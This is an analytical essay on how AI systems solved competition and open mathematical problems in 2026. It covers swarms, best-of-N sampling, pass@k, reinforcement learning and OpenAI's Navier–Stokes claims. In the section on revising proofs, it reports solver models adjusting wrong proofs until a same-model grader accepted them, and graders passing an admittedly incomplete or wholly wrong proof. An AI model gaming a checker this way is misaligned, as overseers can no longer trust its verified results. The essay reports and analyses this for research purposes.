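The choice of language model mattered more than the choice between these versions. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the basic version with two smaller Gemini models, and neither solved any of the nine problems. When the team planned the search, simpler agents had performed poorly on competition problems, so it chose the full version. Models had improved by the time the team compared the two versions, and it expects further improvement to reduce the full version's remaining advantage.

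### Revising a proof or starting again

Agents in the basic version revise one proof many times, while ordinary best-of-N sampling writes each proof from scratch. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on one Putnam problem, B4. Their system includes a tool that writes a proof in ordinary language, which the main agent then translates into Lean. In one arrangement, a model wrote a proof, another model call listed its errors, and the first model revised the proof using that list. In the other, the model wrote every proof from scratch. With the same number of calls, revision led to a complete Lean proof after five rounds, while independent sampling had produced none after ten.

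This result comes from a single problem and could be due to chance. If each fresh proof had a 20% chance of leading to success, ten in a row would fail 11% of the time. Revising a proof also takes a longer prompt than writing a fresh one, so the same number of calls does not mean the same number of tokens.

Results on all 12 competition problems suggest that the tool as a whole helps, since the system solved four without it and 11 with it. But the tool used Gemini 3 Pro, while the main agent used Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may come from adding a second model. The remaining problem, A5, required a separate agent that worked on one difficult lemma without the rest of the proof in its prompt. Liu and colleagues set a budget of about $50 for most problems but about $1,000 for A5.

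Revision can fail in two ways, according to *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In a cognitive plateau, the grader keeps finding faults that the solver cannot fix, and the proof stops improving. In a cognitive well, the solver keeps adjusting a wrong proof until the grader, usually a copy of the same model, accepts it. In one extreme case, a grader from an earlier pipeline by Huang and Yang accepted a proof in 6 of 20 checks even though the proof stated that it was incomplete, apparently checking only the partial results that the proof claimed to establish. After Dang and colleagues deleted the admission, the grader rejected the proof in all 20 checks.

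Their own pipeline tries to escape both traps by testing the doubtful part of a proof separately:

1. Four solvers write proofs, and a strict grader looks for errors. The pipeline accepts a proof that receives full marks three times.
2. If no proof passes, a model picks out the unproved claims on which the best attempts depend.
3. Fresh solvers, who see only the claim and not the proof it came from, try to prove it. Others try to prove its negation.
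4. New solvers receive whatever has been proved or disproved. One solver starts without any of this, in case the earlier work was misleading.

If the claim turns out to be false, the next solvers have a reason to abandon the approach that needed it.

The test was the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 olympiad-style problems with proofs marked out of seven.

| System | Score | Cost per problem |
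| --- | --- | --- |
| Dang and colleagues, with Gemini 3.0 Pro | 67.1% | About $31 on average |
| DeepSeekMath V2 with many parallel proofs | 61.9% | Up to about $3,000 allowed |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | About $372 estimated from a trial run, $1,920 allowed |

The comparison with DeepSeekMath V2 exaggerates the saving because it compares an average cost with a spending limit. The two systems also use different models. A fairer comparison is with Huang and Yang's pipeline when both use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dang and colleagues' system then scored more than twice as high for about $41 per problem, roughly a ninth of the pipeline's estimated $372. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that pipelines with many parallel runs finish sooner.

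To test whether checking the claims separately was responsible, Dang and colleagues removed that step and allowed the solvers and grader the same number of tokens. Six problems that the full pipeline had solved then got less than full marks, and five of those scored 0 or 1. In one of these runs, the internal grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong proof. This supports the explanation, but the test included only problems that the full pipeline had solved after proving at least one such claim. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the full pipeline might also have failed on a few of them in a second run.

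### Why studies of debate disagree

Much of the research on multi-agent systems concerns short questions with a definite answer rather than proofs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the comparisons in nine published studies and found that many had compared a group of agents with one answer from one model. A group can win that comparison simply by producing more answers.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how much this matters. On average over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one model answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5%. But a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

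Multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 percentage points lower across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or with some resource held equal. In three studies of debate, the debating systems beat the sampled baseline in only 17% to 21% of comparisons. In 53 of 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer, it had no advantage over repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies set out to check earlier claims sceptically, so the averages describe this collection and not multi-agent systems in general.

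Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer.

| Method | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote over independent answers | 68.7% |
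| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

In a mixture-of-agents, several model calls write answers, later calls read and combine them, and a last call produces the final answer. Majority voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while the mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment on MMLU-Pro with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and found the reverse. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens (95% interval: 2.8 to 11.8 points). Debate scored 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

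The two studies thus disagree even about the same method on the same benchmark. Model size is probably not the whole reason, since Wunderlich and colleagues report similar trends for the 8-billion-parameter version. A likelier cause is that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured the budget by counting every token read or written, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. A processor can read a whole prompt at once but has to write an answer token by token, so reading other agents' answers uses many tokens but little time. Measuring the budget in running time therefore favours methods in which agents communicate.

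The choice of settings may also have favoured mixture-of-agents. Wunderlich and colleagues varied both the number of model calls per layer and the number of layers in a mixture, but only the number of samples in a vote. The best of many settings on one set of questions looks a little better than it is. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 2.7 points is close to what chance could produce.

A bigger difference between both studies and the work on proofs is that majority voting is a strong competitor on multiple-choice questions but cannot choose among written proofs. Debate's losses to majority voting are therefore weak evidence about a pipeline that writes proofs.

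### Feedback and communication

Replacing independent samples with a multi-agent pipeline often adds both feedback from a verifier while the agents work and communication among them. A single agent can use that feedback too, so a gain from feedback isn't evidence that using multiple agents helps.

| | Agents work separately | Agents communicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside feedback during the work | Majority vote over independent answers | Debate, mixture-of-agents |
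| Outside feedback during the work | Basic version of AlphaProof Nexus; independent agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues | Full version of AlphaProof Nexus; parallel agent teams |

Comparing two methods in the same row shows the effect of communication, and comparing two in the same column shows the effect of feedback. In many published comparisons, the methods differ in both, as when a single prompt is compared with a team that has a verifier. QED and the five single prompts to GPT‑5.5 Pro also differed in both, so the difference in their results could have come from QED's verifiers, its division of the work, its larger budget or a combination of these.

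Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a reason to expect little from communication in the top row. If every agent is a copy of the same model with the same question, their messages add no information about the answer beyond what is in the question. Discussion can still help, because a model may reason better when it has more text to work from, but the same computation could go to more samples or longer reasoning instead. He says communication could add more if the agents start with different evidence, if an outside verifier judges their changes, or if they are different models that make different mistakes.

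Agents with different evidence also need to share it. In another of his experiments, five agents each saw only part of the information needed to choose among four candidates. Debate was 18.2% accurate and a vote that used nearly as many tokens was 1.0% accurate, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all the information was right 92.5% of the time.

Long tasks with an outside scorer meet these conditions more naturally. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all the agents started from the same instructions, but after a few hours each had run different experiments and learned different scores, so a forum post could save another agent from repeating an experiment. The teams and the independent agents had the same verifier, so comparing them isolates the effect of communication fairly well. A single team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the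 12 tasks. However, agents in a team used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone, so the comparison did not hold token use equal.

Part of a team's advantage can come from having more attempts rather than from working together. On the graph classification task, two agents working together for six hours averaged 57.4 points, while one agent working for 12 hours averaged 52.7. The better of two agents who worked separately for six hours scored 57.6.

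Communication may also take time to help. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five matched 33. The gains appeared only after an initial period in which the overhead of coordination outweighed its benefits. A small budget could run out before that period ends.

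The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is the clearest example on open problems of agents succeeding with feedback but no communication. Its agents never saw one another's work, yet they solved all nine Erdős problems with the help of Lean's error messages. Feedback from another copy of the model is less dependable. In the study by Wunderlich and colleagues, a model that criticised and revised its own answers did worse than one that answered once. Lean's messages come from outside the model, so an agent cannot get a false step accepted by repeatedly revising the proof.

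## What a solved problem shows about the model

A proof from a swarm can be just as correct as one from a single attempt, but the method matters for predicting what the model will do on the next problem. A solved problem may be evidence of four different abilities.

| Ability | What it means | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The model usually solves the problem in one attempt | pass@1, from repeated runs |
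| Reach | At least one of an affordable number of attempts succeeds | pass@k for that number |
| Ability of the system | The model solves the problem with a particular harness, set of tools and team | Success rate of complete runs of the system |
| Ability of the organization | A company solves the problem with its models, staff and money | Problems solved out of problems attempted, with the full cost |

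Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Language models can also fail for incidental reasons. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

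Without real ability, a complete, checked proof of an open problem is much harder to produce than a correct answer on a test. Disputes are usually about where that ability lies.

### "A swarm solved it, so the model can solve it"

This argument has three premises:

1. A swarm of copies of a model proved the theorem.
2. Everything in the proof came from those copies.
3. Whatever copies of a model can do together, the model can do.

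People may have supplied some of the ideas, which would make the second premise false. Even a short hint can raise the chance of success tenfold if it names the only strategy that works out of ten that look equally promising. Staff can also help without writing any mathematics, by choosing which group's findings to pass on. A defender of the argument can answer this objection by publishing the prompts and logs.

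The third premise is harder to defend, because it treats an ability of the system as an ability of the model. One defense is that a single agent could do all the swarm's jobs in turn, so the swarm only saves time. A harness could indeed make the same model calls one after another, but it would still have to store the findings and decide what each call reads, so it would be the same system running more slowly.

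An ordinary agent with more time doesn't necessarily work like that. On the graph classification task that Wang and colleagues used, doubling a single agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score by less than a point, while adding a teammate instead raised it by more than five.

More attempts cannot always replace a longer attempt either. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. An agent that doesn't know who the director is has to search for the name first and then for the person. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt doesn't help. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure success under two limits, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use in each. Anyone who claims that a model "can" solve a problem has to specify both.

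The gap between model and system is especially large for long proofs, because the chance of getting every step right shrinks with each added step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "Multiplicative Barrier". If a model gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, it gets all 100 right in 0.6% of attempts. A system that checks every step and retries the failures needs about 105 step attempts in total.

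A swarm's success is therefore good evidence that the model can do the individual steps when given the right material, but much weaker evidence that one agent could find and complete the proof alone.

### "One prompt solved it, so the model is reliable"

The conclusion here is that the model reliably solves problems of this kind. It needs three assumptions:

1. The user submitted the prompt only once.
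2. The product did not run several attempts internally.
3. Nobody chose the problem because the model had already solved it.

The phrase "one prompt" guarantees none of these. The choice of problems can mislead even when the other two assumptions hold. Suppose a company tries 1,000 open problems once each, and the model has a 1% chance of solving each one. It will solve about ten, and the company can truthfully report that each took one attempt and one prompt. If the company reran the solved problems, the model would still have only a 1% chance on each.

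Even with all three assumptions, one success is little evidence of reliability. A model with a 5% success rate succeeds on its first attempt 5% of the time, so a single success rules out only rates below about 5% at the 95% confidence level.

A long list of solved problems helps us judge a model only if we know how many problems the company attempted. With one attempt per problem, 300 solved problems would mean an average success rate of 75% if the company tried 400 problems and 3% if it tried 10,000.

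Rerunning the solved problems would be a more direct test. The company could submit each prompt to the same model 20 more times, without giving it access to the published solution. If the success rate on each problem were 1%, the model would fail all 20 new runs on about 82% of the problems. If the rate were 50%, it would solve nearly all the problems several times.

### "Best-of-N is brute force, so success is luck"

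This argument underrates the model, while the other two overrate it:

1. Best-of-N sampling tries many candidates and keeps one that passes a check.
2. With enough candidates, even a random process would produce a correct proof.
3. Success therefore comes from luck and computing power, with little ability involved.

The second premise is true, but "enough" would be an absurdly large number. One way to see this is to measure how much information the selection supplies. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 10,000 samples supplies at most

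log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the selection supplies less information than a single token can carry.

A proof of several pages has thousands of tokens, but many different wordings would be equally correct, so counting every token would exaggerate the information the proof needs. Suppose that only 200 tokens have to be exactly right, and that a random process has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting each one. Those tokens require about 3,320 bits. Selection supplied 13 of those bits, and the rest came from the model and its prompt.

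A probability bound supports the same conclusion. If one sample succeeds with probability p, then the probability that at least one of N samples succeeds is at most N × p. Drawing 10,000 samples can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most 10,000.

| Chance that one sample succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
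| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (the random process above) | 1 in 10⁹⁹⁶ |

A success within 10,000 samples is thus likely only if p is around 1 in 10,000 or higher. Luck still matters, since a model with p at 1 in 10,000 would fail 37% of the time. Trying many problems also gives luck a larger role. With 10,000 samples on each of 1,000 problems, a model with p at 1 in a million on every problem would solve about ten. But choosing among 1,000 problems adds only another 10 bits, still far less than the information in a long proof.

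The brute-force argument works much better for problems with short answers. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers among them. Picking one of 30 answers takes 4.9 bits, so selecting among attempts can supply the whole answer. With 8,192 attempts per problem, an ordinary open model got every problem right at least once. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

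### Why a swarm's success gives no value of p

The table applies only to independent samples with the same chance of success. In a swarm, an agent's chance depends on what the other agents have already found, so there is no single p to estimate.

Suppose a proof consists of 20 lemmas, and an agent that has the earlier lemmas proves the next one half the time. An agent working alone, with one try at each lemma, completes the proof about one time in a million. According to the table, 10,000 such agents working separately would have a 1% chance of success. If they shared every lemma that passed a reliable check, they would need about 40 tries at lemmas in total and would almost certainly succeed.

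The checker can also supply much more information when agents build on checked work. Choosing the best of 10,000 attempts at each of 20 lemmas could supply up to 266 bits, compared with 13 for choosing among 10,000 finished proofs.

A swarm's success doesn't show whether communication between the agents helped. Perhaps one agent in 10,000 would have found the proof anyway, or perhaps no agent could have found it alone in any realistic number of attempts. Telling these cases apart requires running the agents separately on the same problem.

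### Reinforcement learning and the meaning of pass@k

Researchers also disagree about whether pass@k measures a model's underlying ability. Much of this debate concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely in future. Some researchers think this lets a model solve new problems, while others think it only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

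Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. On a set of AIME problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

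They concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate however many attempts it was given.

One reply is that the base models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On two easier benchmarks the benefit was less clear, and on a third there was none. Another language model, with only 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning, so some of its verdicts may have been wrong.

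Guessing cannot explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes all the tests.

Some of the apparent overtaking may have been noise. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine publicly released trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang looked for strong evidence that each model was ahead of its base model with few attempts and behind with more. Only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after Yang corrected for testing several models.

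Token limits also affected the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. On the same problems, the base model never overtook the trained one at this limit but clearly did at 32,000 tokens, so its failures at the lower limit were partly due to running out of tokens.

With the higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang still found that two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than their base model, while two larger trained models showed no clear loss. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Training helped on most of the other hard problems.

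Success on one problem can be a poor guide to success on another, even if the two seemed equally hard for the model before training. For example, a base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

A small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is less informative than its conclusion suggests. The paper concludes that training sharpens a model but doesn't expand what it can do, and calls this answer "decisive". The success rate with one attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts, it fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These two rates match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall could come from a single problem.

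### Evidence that training can extend reach

A model's average pass@k can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable.

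They blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds in one of eight attempts at a problem, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further practice on that problem can therefore hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

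In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of letters by fixed rules, with a limit of 256 tokens per solution. The model couldn't solve the harder puzzles within this limit by applying one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it learned to combine rules. For instance, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

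Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve puzzles of this difficulty within 16 attempts. A model with 4 billion parameters made a similar gain on logic circuits. The token limit makes these gains look larger, because the untrained models might have solved more puzzles step by step with more tokens. But the shortcuts were valid and reusable, and the models had not seen them in their earlier training.

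What a model can learn from training may depend on how often it happens to succeed while practising. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a toy world to try another tool after the usual one had failed. The models trained on groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and could learn the new behaviour from a group only if at least one attempt used it and succeeded. A training run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of producing a model that learned the behaviour.

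None of 90 training runs learned the right switch when it appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the earlier training data. At the 1 in 232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much training. The behaviour had been too rare for the original amount of training.

For agents that use tools, the evidence is mixed. Zhai and colleagues gave each agent 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to build on another. After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five questions that the base model had missed and lost one, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with an agent trained to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and the reverse happened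 once. On mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, the reinforcement-learning agent gained three and lost three.

The literature therefore doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learning only improves reliability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

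Pass@k remains a useful measure of what a particular model can solve in k attempts, if the answers are hard to guess and the token limit is generous. It does not measure what the model could learn with more training. With unlimited attempts, it would approach 100% and stop being informative.

Epoch AI suggested checking whether a new model's gains on the FrontierMath benchmark include problems that no earlier model had solved. Such gains are evidence of a real advance in ability, while gains only on problems that some earlier model had solved at least once are an improvement in reliability.

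### Typical use and the most a model could do

Someone who uses a model for everyday work mostly needs to know how reliable it is. Even models with the same average pass@1 can differ in reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but a user can learn which problems to give the second model and then trust its answers.

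The paper therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five sets of unfamiliar mathematics problems, a base model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 22.7% and 12.0%, respectively.

Reach matters more to someone with a large budget and a good verifier, and ranking models by it can give a different order. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, GPT‑5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt and ChatGPT Agent solved 27%. With 16 attempts per problem, ChatGPT Agent led 49% to 45%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts are most valuable on problems a model solves only occasionally. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves the model unable to solve those problems can make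 it worse for a large search.

To estimate the most a model could do, a tester should use the strongest known method, including good tools, feedback during the work, many attempts and teams of agents. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one success. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. On their browser-exploit task, scored from 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten agents using the same model averaged 5.40.

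Even a thorough test of this kind gives only a lower limit on what the model could do, because someone may later find a better harness or a better way to organise the agents. The test also measures the model together with everything the tester added, so its result does not reliably predict what an ordinary user will get from one request.

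## How the announced results of 2026 were obtained

OpenAI made two large mathematical announcements in autumn 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof, announced on 8 September, took about 10,000 agents and a budget in the millions of dollars. The 372 results announced on 6 October each took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly everything known about how the agents worked in either case comes from OpenAI.

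### What the Navier–Stokes proof settles

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid. On the right, ν is the viscosity, a kind of internal friction that smooths the motion, and f is any outside force. The second equation keeps the volume of each piece of fluid constant. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

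In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether smooth motion can break down. In a breakdown, or singularity, the speed grows without bound within a finite time. The institute formulated the problem as four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Statements A and B are that smooth motion stays smooth forever if no outside force acts. Statements C and D are that some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown.

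OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms that spirals inward and becomes longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. Solving the first equation for f gives the force that would produce any given flow, but for most flows that break down, the force breaks down too. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the other terms grow enormously but cancel so exactly that the force left over stays smooth.

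### How the swarm found it

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other well-known problems. The agents worked in separate groups of various sizes and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Staff gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others received C and D, so the effort as a whole didn't depend on guessing right about whether smooth motion can break down. In the Cycle Double Cover run, by contrast, every agent had been prompted to assume the conjecture was true.

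OpenAI had included an easier problem, whether the Euler equations can develop a singularity without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that the equations can. After this result, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available during the run.

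Staff encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex to pass the best of the agents' own insights on to other groups, including the one that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) similarly describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

The agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them had started. GPT‑6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

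The total was at most 880,000 agent-hours, which is 10,000 agents multiplied by 88 hours. This is an upper limit because the 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents on any problem, and The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* puts the number of agents at "as many as 10,000". The Euler solution cannot have appeared before about the fiftieth hour, so the concentrated effort after it lasted at most about 38 hours. If the winning group reached its full size only after the Euler solution appeared, the total was well under half of 880,000.

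OpenAI also reported that the Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. With 10,000 agents, that is an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or about 48,000 tokens (some 70 pages) for every message sent. These averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run, but they suggest that the agents spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on messaging one another.

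The effort used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems. More than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's announcement reports only one solution among those, the Euler result.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting the cost at "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT‑6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The model in the swarm may cost more or less to run than GPT‑6 Astra, and the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the process was very expensive but added that such costs tend to fall.

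### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems for about a year. Scientific American reports that they used Anthropic's models to develop an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity. They confirmed the proof in Lean.

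The pair had also used OpenAI's Codex. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Buckmaster's account of a call with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Sébastien Bubeck. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them, because the sessions contained the pair's drafts. Axios points out that other scientists who use these products for unpublished work have the same reason to worry.

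OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

By OpenAI's account, it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge after finishing the Lean check on 6 September. Because of the rumour, its researchers believed the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, and it offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It then learned that their result was about the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI offered to show them all of its prompts, and later the proof.

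OpenAI's defence relies partly on the difference between the results, so it helps to see which equations each side had dealt with.

| | No outside force | Smooth outside force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euler equations (no friction) | OpenAI's agents | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes equations (with friction) | Neither side | OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI stresses that its Euler result is for a fluid without an outside force, while the pair's is for a fluid with one. That is a real difference, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does use an outside force, as the pair's did. This overlap doesn't show that OpenAI used the pair's ideas. The company says its proofs differ significantly from theirs, which mathematicians can judge from the published proofs. Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the pair's drafts influenced the model through its training data.

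Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour helped. OpenAI said it started the run because of the rumour, which contained no mathematics but suggested that problems of this kind could now be solved. That information would be useful to a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a 90-year-old problem.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in an online repository, grouped into 372 sets of related results. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), a set may contain a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. There are therefore almost twice as many manuscripts as problems.

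One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

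The company says that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 sets correspond to about 9.3% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it attempted. They note that OpenAI reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The two rates are hard to compare, because a company can change its success rate by choosing easier or harder problems.

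OpenAI's announcement gives the number of problems attempted, which many developers don't publish, but not how many times the model tried each one. Suppose it tried every problem ten times, for 40,000 attempts in total. The share of attempts that succeeded could then be anywhere from 0.9%, if the model solved each of the solved problems only once, to 9.3%, if every attempt at those problems succeeded. A user deciding whether to try the model once on a new problem would want to know where in this range the actual rate falls.

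The cost estimate also leaves out failed attempts. The three hours of ChatGPT Pro are an average over the published results, and Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result. If every failed problem cost as much as a solved one, the true cost per result would be nearly 11 times as high, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Failures could cost more than successes if the model kept working until it reached a limit.

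#### Lean proofs and withdrawals

OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts might contain errors. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts in Lean, or about 42%. The share of the 372 problems with a Lean proof could differ, since the 42% counts manuscripts. OpenAI had by then removed three papers over a sign error, which left 719.

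Leech and colleagues counted 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. If none of the 17 had a Lean proof, 4% of the manuscripts without one had a known error. Both figures cover only the first few days and could easily rise as specialists read the longer papers.

For the results in Lean, the main remaining risk is that the problem was mistranslated. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. This matters less for one of the most important results, which is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library,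 which leaves little room for a mistake. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

A result without its own Lean proof may depend on others in the release. For example, the 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which were unconfirmed at the time, and an error in either could invalidate it.

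This dependence also makes the method less clear. If the agent received the two supporting results from earlier runs, the three runs together were closer to a pipeline than to one sample. If it proved everything in one run and OpenAI later divided the work into separate papers, "one agent" would be accurate.

#### The exception to the standard procedure

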